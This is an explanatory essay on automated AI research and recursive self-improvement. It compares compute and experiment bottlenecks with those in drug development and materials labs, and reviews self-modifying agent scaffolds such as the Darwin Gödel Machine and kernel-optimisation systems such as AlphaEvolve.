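# AI research that improves its own researchers, and whether it escapes the bottlenecks of other sciences

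## How AI systems are built and what AI researchers do

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes artificial intelligence systems more capable. It includes collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, designing better chips and building tools for AI models to use. This definition comes from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the record of a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

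AI research differs from other sciences in that its results can help with the research itself. A new AI model can write code, run experiments and interpret data, so it can help build the next model, whereas a new medicine does not help chemists design the next medicine. A feedback loop is any way in which a result of AI research increases the capacity to do more of it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term more narrowly for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. The wider sense also covers partial help, which is already routine. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an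 "intelligence explosion".

### From an idea to a released model

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, which are networks of simple mathematical operations with a huge number of adjustable settings. During training, a computer adjusts those settings little by little until the model's output scores better on some measure. Nobody writes the finished behaviour by hand, so ideas for better models are mostly about training (what data to use, how to lay out the network, which outputs to reward). Researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it.

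One such idea is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique developed by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent something equally good. Suppose a large laboratory wanted SDPO in its next model.

Proposing an improvement to an AI system costs almost nothing, but finding out which proposals are good is expensive. A frontier company has many plausible directions to choose from and, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, has to spend heavily on experiments to learn which of them work at scale.

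A researcher first tests a new technique on a small scale by writing the code, assembling a set of training problems and training two copies of a modest model, one with the new technique and one with the best existing method. Owen and Bye gave each of their agents 3,000 GPU-hours for this kind of work, which costs thousands of dollars. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one graphics chip, the standard hardware for training AI. Training is partly random, so a useless method can look good if somebody repeats the run often enough and keeps the best score. A new method can also score higher but slow training so much that the old method would have caught up in the same time. Owen and Bye had to correct for both effects when they graded their agents' submissions.

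If SDPO works in small tests, the laboratory tries it on larger models, because a method that works on small models can fail on large ones. In April 2026 Anthropic published research on having a weaker model supervise a stronger one; the result was excellent in the original test setting but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People in the industry often call these preparatory experiments "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Big runs spread across many machines, and somebody has to watch them for signs of failure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a matter of rules of thumb and on-the-spot intervention. Failures can have mundane causes, as when one obscure debugging flag made a routine upgrade at Anthropic crash tens of thousands of training jobs.

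The next step is to decide whether SDPO goes into the core training run, which is meant to produce the next major model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), much of AI research is labour-intensive work to reach this point. Researchers must design the improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into the run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others.

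The core run starts with pretraining, a long phase in which the model learns from a very large body of data, chiefly by predicting the next fragment of text. A new network layout would have to be ready before this phase began, but SDPO is not used in it. Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge that is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model performs tasks and behaves, and SDPO would be used at this stage. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another language model) scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks come in "environments", which are simulated settings with a scoring rule, and laboratories want many of them. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop about generating around a thousand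 with internal AI tools.

Staff evaluate a model both during and after training. They test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with scored answers, and look for dangerous abilities and misconduct. Their findings can change the schedule. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined work with its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking capabilities.

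Once a model passes its tests, the company starts using it internally, often before releasing it to customers, as Toner and colleagues report. Public release brings in users and money, but the feedback loop depends on internal use, which lets the new model help with the next round of proposals, code and experiments.

### Who does what

Laboratories divide this work between two main roles, which overlap. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets and environments. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work more finely, into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It borrows its approach from a long-standing system for classifying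 occupations.

The division into phases matters because automation reaches some phases before others. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If so, much of the field's progress comes from engineering, which AI systems took up first. But speeding up one phase does not speed up the others. A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the whole process however much the rest improves. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become future bottlenecks. It names computing power as another limit.

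### Three uses of computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the largest physical input to AI development. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

AI companies use experiment compute to try out ideas, and final training compute for the run, including pretraining and post-training, that produces a released model. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined: 9.6 percent of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, training data generated by existing models, and models that were never released. These estimates have wide error bars, and they are of spending rather than computation. Experiments leave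 chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual computation.

Inference compute is used to run trained models, most visibly to serve customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for auditing how AI companies use their chips, Dean and Larsen (2026) separately count the inference a company does for itself: evaluations, internal coding agents, and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Those attempts are also part of training, so the categories overlap.

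Chips can also be moved fairly easily between jobs. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, and increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Unlike a biology laboratory, an AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between using them to run experiments and using them to run the AI researcher that designs the experiments.

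Better methods can replace some of this hardware. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches last year's test scores with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and the laboratory can either train an equally good model for half the price or spend the same amount on a better one. Reducing inference compute, which is the compute used to run a trained model, is a separate gain that doesn't change the cost of training.

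### What an automated AI researcher is

A language model alone only turns input into output. To do research, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a way to run many steps. The scaffold sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model produces a command, such as one to run a test on some code. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. Some scaffolds also let the model write notes for later use or start other agents to work on parts of the task.

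Anthropic's staff once copied short snippets out of a chatbot and pasted them into their files. The amount of code each engineer contributed stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. The models also improved over that period, so the scaffold that let Claude run code can't account for the whole increase.

An automated AI researcher is a model, its scaffold, and the computing power it runs on. Computing power is part of the definition because a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, but each running copy needs chips. If two laboratories have the same model and scaffold, but one has ten times the hardware, it can run about ten times as many copies. The definition covers systems with different degrees of autonomy, from an agent that carries out one well-specified experiment to a system that could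 run all of AI R&D.

A laboratory can improve its automated researchers in four ways. It can run more copies, each on its own task; Chan and colleagues expect large numbers to work in parallel, around the clock, as long as there is enough compute. It can run the copies faster, by using faster chips or more efficient software to run the model. It can train a more capable model, which succeeds at tasks that earlier models got wrong. Or it can give the copies better tools by improving the scaffold, without changing the model.

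More copies of an AI researcher, faster copies, better tools and more capable copies each help research in different ways. When an experiment occupies its chips for a week, a hundred copies can prepare a hundred such experiments, if there are chips to run them, but they cannot make any of them end sooner. A faster copy saves time only before and after the run. A better tool might catch a bug that would have ruined the run on its third day. A more capable copy might see that an experiment that needs less compute would answer the same question, or that the question was not worth a week.

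As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at leading laboratories. At Anthropic, Claude's share of newly merged code passed 80 percent by May. AI systems also lead a growing minority of the research, while people supervise them and set the priorities. By Anthropic's count, Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

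Experts disagree about where this leads. Some of the observers whom Toner and colleagues describe see the early stages of the process Good had in mind, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. At the workshop, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Which of these happens depends mostly on how strong the feedback is and how long each cycle takes. The feedback is strong if each improvement in automated researchers makes the next one easier, rather than being used up by the growing difficulty of research. A cycle runs from finding an improvement to using it in the systems that do the research.

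## Why AI research might escape the bottlenecks of biology and materials science

People who doubt that automated AI research will accelerate without limit often point to the natural sciences, where researchers already use AI in much of their work. AI made thinking and calculating far faster, but often not whole projects, because they still had to wait for a furnace, a measuring instrument or a patient. If AI research involves similar waits, better AI researchers will shorten only part of it.

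### Protein structures and clinical trials

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted shapes from the chain's sequence more accurately than any earlier method. In Google DeepMind's *Impact stories*, John McGeehan, a former director of the Centre for Enzyme Innovation, recalls that AlphaFold did in a weekend what had taken the centre months and years. The public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and over 3 million researchers have used it, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*.

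Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that attaches to it and changes what it does. Doctors then have to test the molecule in people, and this stage has not become shorter. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, matching the 2022 peak, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The numbers come from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, whose *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports the ten years as a median.

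That median is weak evidence about AlphaFold itself, because a drug that completed ten years of trials in 2025 entered them around 2015, before AlphaFold 2 existed. The parts of the process that reflect recent work are more informative, and they got slower too. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. Designing a better molecule does little to shorten enrollment or these gaps.

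Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase I, the first round of human tests, a substantially higher rate than comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II, the two groups had similar success rates. The AI-enabled group was small, and success rates across the industry did not change.

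A drug that is more likely to succeed can still need a long trial. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speculated in an interview that trials might take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, responds with the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on a type of rat that predicts the human response unusually well, and 83.7 percent of the final, Phase III trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 percent across diseases. Yet those trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years. They test whether the drug prevents fractures, which are rare, so investigators must wait until enough have happened to compare the groups.

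Some trials can be shortened. Investigators may stop one early if the drug is overwhelmingly effective, and regulators may accept an earlier sign of benefit, such as higher bone density instead of fewer fractures. But qualifying bone density for that purpose took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) points out that some of the slowness is deliberate, since trials exist to catch unsafe drugs.

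At Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of Google's parent Alphabet in 2021, design has advanced much faster than clinical testing. In February 2026 the company announced a design system with more than double the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. When it raised $5 billion that November, its first drug programmes had not yet reached clinical trials, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026).

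### Materials laboratories

Materials scientists have to make a material before they can measure it. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that searched for solids that could conduct lithium ions in batteries. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 read the earlier results and proposed new compositions. Robots inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box then weighed, mixed and heated the powders and ground up the product. People still sealed each sample by hand before it went to the X-ray instrument.

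The laboratory made 352 samples this way. For each sample, weighing took about 19 minutes, mixing 20, and grinding and preparation for the X-ray 37. A heating cycle took 21 hours on average. If the three short steps had taken no time, a sample would have been ready only about 6 percent sooner.

Extra furnaces would let the laboratory process more samples until another step ran out of capacity. The laboratory runs two furnaces, each holding up to six samples that need the same heating, so 352 samples require about 26 days of heating with both furnaces always full. If the grinding station handles one sample at a time, it can serve just under six furnaces. But the agents cannot learn from a sample until its 21 hours in the furnace are over, however many furnaces there are.

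The system in *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) uses a different technique, heating narrow stripes on a thin film. Each heating takes about 15 seconds and the X-ray measurement about 8 more. Computers then need between 35 seconds and a little over two minutes to process the data and choose the next stripe. At about two minutes a cycle, the system gets through 600 stripes in 20 hours, and computation takes up roughly four-fifths of that time. Instant computation would make this laboratory about five times as fast, but would barely speed up the one in Berkeley.

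Researchers are also trying to speed up the slow steps themselves. Nanowerk (2025) describes a chemistry laboratory that used to sit idle for up to an hour while each reaction finished. Its designers rebuilt it so that chemicals flow through continuously while instruments take measurements. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose predicting expensive measurements from cheap ones. For example, a quick hardness test can predict how much pulling force a metal withstands, unless the metal has hidden pores, which the hardness test would miss. Their agent would run the expensive test only when its prediction was uncertain.

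### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to any process with a fast part and a slow part. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, and the rest becomes *r* times faster, the whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (*p*/*s* + (1 − *p*)/*r*)

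If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, making the thinking 10 times faster cuts the total to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so the project runs 1.82 times faster. Thinking 100 times faster raises the speedup to 1.98, and instant thinking would raise it only to 2. But if the research also halves the time spent on experiments, thinking 10 times faster gives a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 3.33. Once thinking is fast, halving experiment time speeds up the project far more than another tenfold gain in thinking.

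Amdahl's law matters most for forecasts of very large speed-ups. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, assumed that AI would eventually multiply the pace of AI research by 25, then 250, then 2,000. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman objected that speed-ups this large require nearly every detail of the work to get faster. A commenter in the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* calculated that if 1 percent of the work stays at its old speed, the overall speed-up can't exceed 100. For a speed-up of 2,000, at most 0.05 percent of the work can stay at its old speed.

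The forecasters replied that better judgement can make up for slow experiments. An AI that ran experiments no faster than people, but chose them much better, could still more than double the pace of progress. In the formula, this counts as an increase in *r*, because needing half as many experiments saves as much time as running each one twice as fast. Newman accepted that this can happen but doubted that it applies to all of AI research, which also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and monitoring training runs.

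One commenter thought Newman had focused on the wrong obstacle. Pure mathematics also consists of many different activities, but a vast number of very fast copies of the best mathematicians would presumably speed up all of them. Variety alone is therefore no obstacle if all the activities consist of thinking. AI research could still be held back by something that thinking does not supply, above all computing power. Newman later conceded, in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, that he had misread the forecast's use of the term "superhuman AI researcher", though he still found the very high multipliers hard to accept.

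### The argument that AI research is different

Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion rested on a short argument, which he published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at all such activities could design a better one, and the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Applied to today's AI research, and without assuming full automation, the argument runs like this:

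1. AI research produces better AI.
2. Better AI does better AI research.
3. The gain therefore returns to the activity that produced it, as it does not when AI does biology.
4. So the bottlenecks of automated biology will not hold back automated AI research.

AI research speeds up its own progress only if the AI it produces is better at AI research. Cheaper video generation, for example, may do nothing for the systems that design experiments. Progress can also be uneven. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose training depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each accounts for half of the computing cost. If AI makes one of them 10 times more efficient, the total cost falls from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.82, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this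 a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some processes also have a ceiling. Software that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most double its efficiency.

Better AI helps with AI research, and leading companies already use it routinely, but how much it helps is far less certain. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball starts from Amodei's estimate that human-led research improves a company's algorithmic efficiency by about 400 percent a year. Automated researchers might raise that to 4,000 percent if humans have missed many gains for lack of time, but Ball thinks this is unlikely. People may already find most of the practical gains, in which case automation might raise the rate to 800 percent, or only to 480. Ball offers these figures as scenarios and does not derive them from measurements, but they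 show that the benefit could be large or small.

AI research differs from biology in that its results improve the automated researchers who do it. Automated biologists improve too. When OpenAI releases a stronger model, the Berkeley laboratory can use it to choose better samples, just as an AI company can use it to choose better experiments. But the stronger model comes from AI research, so the results of AI research, not biology, set the rate at which automated researchers in both fields improve.

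The natural sciences also have a feedback loop, through data, so the contrast is not perfect. The agents in Berkeley saw the result of each round before they planned the next. Of the first 75 samples they proposed, one had both good conductivity and high purity, compared with four of the last 75. This looks like learning, though the numbers are small. In medicine, better models need data from people, which come from trials, so Teslo concludes that the loop can go no faster than the trials.

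### Whether recursion is new

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", argued in a 2008 essay of that name that such feedback differs in kind from earlier progress. People have accumulated knowledge, built tools and founded institutions with brains whose basic design they could not change. An AI that can rewrite its own program improves the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to die out quickly or to explode, since steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

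The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky that year and doubted that the loop was new. Blacksmiths use tools to make better tools, and an economy invests part of what it produces in producing more. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer behind the computer mouse, who set out to build computer tools that would help a team build still better ones. The tools were influential, but the team did not get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity*, also from 2008, described how farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow much faster, and suggested that intelligent machines might cause another sudden acceleration. He and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether one self-improving system could get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

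Cunningham and colleagues agree with Hanson on the narrow point that feedback loops are common. They write that most technologies arguably feed back into themselves, as when engineers design new computer chips on computers that use older ones, and that AI has done so for a long time. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this feedback has been too weak to accelerate progress without a continually growing number of researchers. The existence of a loop in AI research is therefore very little evidence that progress will accelerate. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for the same reason, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or some other input may run short.

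Amdahl's law helps separate what Yudkowsky got right from the rest of his argument. In all the older feedback loops, human thinking was one of the inputs that stayed at the same speed. Better tools let an engineer do more, but the engineer still had to understand the problem. If AI takes over the thinking, one of the oldest limits on technological feedback goes away. Hanson's examples cannot rule this out, because none of them involved machines taking over the thinking. The other limits remain, and Good's argument leaves them out by treating the design of a machine as the whole job, when somebody also has to build and test it.

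Eric Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI improvement as a loop that runs through many separate tools and the people who coordinate them. Today's AI does not rewrite itself in the way Yudkowsky had in mind. An early example of such a tool is automatic differentiation, software that works out how to adjust a network's settings during training. Researchers used to derive that mathematics by hand for each type of model, and the software opened the field to many more people. Drexler expects only incremental gains from relieving one bottleneck, but a revolution from relieving all of them.

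### Feedback that reaches the slow step

Even if the first three premises hold, AI research may not escape biology's bottlenecks, because every gain could go back into AI research and still speed up only the thinking. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it thinking and half experiments, and produces a better AI researcher that carries out the next project. The table compares two cases. In the first, each new researcher thinks 10 times faster than the last, but experiments take just as long. In the second, each researcher also finds a way to halve the time experiments take.

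| | Only thinking gets faster | Experiments also take half as long each time |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | 12 months | 12 months |
| After one improvement | 6.6 months | 3.6 months |
| After two | 6.06 months | 1.56 months |
| After three | 6.006 months | 0.76 months |

Both columns include recursive self-improvement. In the first, it stops helping after a couple of rounds, because the project can't take less than six months. In the second, each project takes less than half as long as the one before. The second column is deliberately generous, since it assumes that researchers can always find another halving, however many they have already found.

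AI research fits the second column better than biology does, because its experiments are computations. Hur and Lee compare laboratory work with autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes a training program, runs it, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Repeating this cycle on a computer takes few resources, whereas each round in a physical laboratory uses time, materials and capacity on the measuring instruments.

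Advances in AI research can also speed up its own experiments or reduce the number needed. A training method that reaches the same result with half the computation halves the computation needed for every later test that can use it. Faster software for running models shortens evaluations, and a model with better judgement may need fewer tests. By contrast, a better lithium conductor does not make a furnace heat faster, and a better osteoporosis drug does not make fractures happen sooner in the comparison group. This effect on experiments is a stronger reason to expect AI research to differ from biology than a feedback loop alone, because experiments set the pace of the work.

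The size of this advantage depends on what experiments the research requires. Autoresearch works on small models, and a laboratory may still have to pay for a test on a large model before it can trust the result. If chips are scarce, these tests will wait in a queue, much as samples in Berkeley wait for a furnace. A laboratory that halves the cost of an experiment may also decide to run one twice as large, in which case results would take as long as before.

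## Better agent software and cheaper computation, which help without retraining

A laboratory can improve its automated researchers without retraining the model they run on. It can rewrite the scaffold so that the same model succeeds more often, or speed up the code that trains and runs models so that the same chips do more work. AI agents now help with both, and a laboratory can use the results as soon as they pass their tests.

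### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical AI system. For example, a tool for running tests might help an agent that uses one model but confuse an agent that uses another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with trial and error.

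Their system starts with one simple coding agent. The scaffold gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, one tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The software picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
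2. **Propose a change.** A model reads the logs of the parent's test attempts and describes one new feature that might help.
3. **Make the change.** The parent receives that description as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is its child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. The strongest children go on to a total of 200.
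5. **Keep the child if it works.** Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent from that run had scored 38 percent on the 50 exercises used to select it. Choosing the top scorer from many noisy tests exaggerates its ability, so the 30.7 percent from the full benchmark is more reliable.

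A human programmer might have made the same changes. Agents began to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage of text, and attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

Keeping the weaker agents helped. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each new agent could build only on the latest one, a single bad edit made later improvements harder. With the archive, two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench had scored worse than their own parents.

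The improved scaffold also raised the SWE-bench scores of other models, from 19 to 59.5 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only from 23 to 33 percent for o3-mini, an OpenAI model. A laboratory can therefore keep some scaffold improvements when it changes models, though their value may change a great deal.

Later systems keep the same loop but change individual steps. Earlier agents planned each edit by studying one attempt at one task, usually a failure. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares results across tasks and agents to find changes that help more generally. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that gives a verdict before the full test and, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), evolves along with the coding agents. Live-SWE-agent, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while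 working on a task.

Scores have risen too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a gain from 17 to 53 percent on part of SWE-bench for SICA, a 2025 system that edits its own code. It also lists a score of 78.3 percent for a 2026 system that uses a newer model, Qwen3.6. But the systems used different models and samples of tasks, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the progress came from better self-improvement.

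All these systems depend on a model that they do not change. Zhang and colleagues' best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent but fell short of the best closed ones. The researchers expect the model's ability to limit what further scaffold changes can achieve. Better models have since gone well past that agent's level, and Anthropic reports that they solve almost all of SWE-bench.

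### Whether better coders make better improvers

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their programming scores and then uses them to improve the next agents. Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving agents. This is plausible because an agent's scaffold is a program, so editing it is a programming task.

A control run tested whether agents that code better are also better at improving agents. The original agent made all the edits in this run, so later agents could get better at the benchmark but never did the editing. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. When the improved agents did the editing, progress continued for longer and reached a higher score, so within programming, the better coders were also better at improving agents.

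However, an agent that programs well can still produce descendants that perform poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants as well as its own. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this method as a response to the mismatch between benchmark scores and potential for self-improvement. The drawback is that a new agent has no descendants to judge it by.

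Outside programming, an agent can get better at its task without getting any better at editing its own code, as *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out with the example of writing poetry. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed procedure, which agents could not edit, to turn test logs into proposals. The *Hyperagents* system lets agents rewrite that procedure too.

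On Polyglot, the new system gained about as much as the old one despite this freedom. It did much better than the old one at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. The researchers then took agents that had evolved on those two jobs and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The evolved agents still built these graders well, and almost all of the benefit came from their improvement procedure rather than their code for the original jobs. The procedure had acquired a lasting memory and a way to track how earlier versions had performed.

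That is good evidence that agents can learn to improve software in a way that carries over to new problems, but it is not evidence of acceleration. The models and tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, and the researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement."

How much a better scaffold helps AI research depends on how closely the work resembles the tests. An agent that fixes more bugs helps with research engineering straight away. SWE-bench does not test whether an agent can choose a worthwhile experiment, so a higher score is only weak evidence about that part of the job.

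### Faster code for training and running models

A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Training a model repeats these operations an enormous number of times, so engineers work hard to make kernels fast.

AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, searches for faster code with a loop much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that it edits other programs rather than its own scaffold. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests run and score each version, and a database stores the results for later proposals. AlphaEvolve needs problems whose solutions a computer can score, such as making code faster.

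According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made an important kernel in Gemini 23 percent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for about 5 percent of training time, so even making it run instantly would have shortened training by only that much.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, by up to 32.5 percent. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power for as long as Google uses it.

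AlphaEvolve also saves engineers time. It optimises a kernel in days of automated experiments, where experts used to take weeks. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta that cut development from weeks to hours and made most of the versions tested in one case study between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. A year after AlphaEvolve's launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular part of the company's infrastructure work and had doubled the training speed of one of the largest models at Klarna, a payments company. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google's engineers had already worked on heavily.

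Anthropic tests this skill by giving each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

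The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is large and took less than a year, but it does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends using the test to compare models with each other and with people. The human figure is what a person achieves in part of a day, not the most a person could achieve.

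More efficient training code helps research by making experiments cheaper. If every experiment costs 1 percent less, a laboratory can run about one extra experiment for every hundred with the same budget.

### More researchers on the same chips

Faster code for running models, by contrast, lets a laboratory run more automated researchers on the same chips, because those researchers are themselves models. If a laboratory has 1,000 chips for automated researchers and each chip can run 20 copies at a useful speed, it can run 20,000 copies. Code that gets 25 percent more output from each chip would let it run 25,000 copies at the same speed, or run the original 20,000 on 800 chips and use the other 200 for experiments.

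A better scaffold can have the same effect. If an agent needs half as many steps to finish a task, the same chips can finish twice as many tasks. In either case, some of the extra capacity can go into finding the next saving, which completes the feedback loop.

The size of the benefit depends on how much of a laboratory's computing power goes to AI researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues use in their analysis. Since the share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. Halving the compute that coding agents need would free 0.5 percent of research compute if they used 1 percent of it, and 15 percent if they used 30 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share, so nobody outside the companies can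 work out how large the benefit is today.

### Why easy gains run out

Running more copies of an agent does not help much if they can all find only the same improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to an orchard where people and robots pick apples, each of which is a possible improvement. The robots work cheaply and quickly but reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree.

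Let *λ* be the share of apples within the robots' reach. Let *a* and *h* be the amount of robot and human effort, each multiplied by the speed at which that kind of picker finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

share left = *λ* × e^(−*a* − *h*) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*h*)

The first term covers the lower branches, where robots and people both pick, and the second covers the upper branches, where only people pick. Suppose there are 100 apples, the robots can reach 40 of them, and people do nothing. One unit of robot effort (*a* = 1) picks about 25 apples. A second unit picks about 9 more and a third about 3, and the total never exceeds 40 however much robot effort the laboratory adds.

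This explains how an agent can beat a person on a small budget and lose on a large one. Cunningham and Shetty estimated, very loosely, that an agent in early 2026 could improve a well-studied piece of code by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agent again would not produce the same gain. The sensible plan is to use agents until their returns fall to those of people, and then switch to people.

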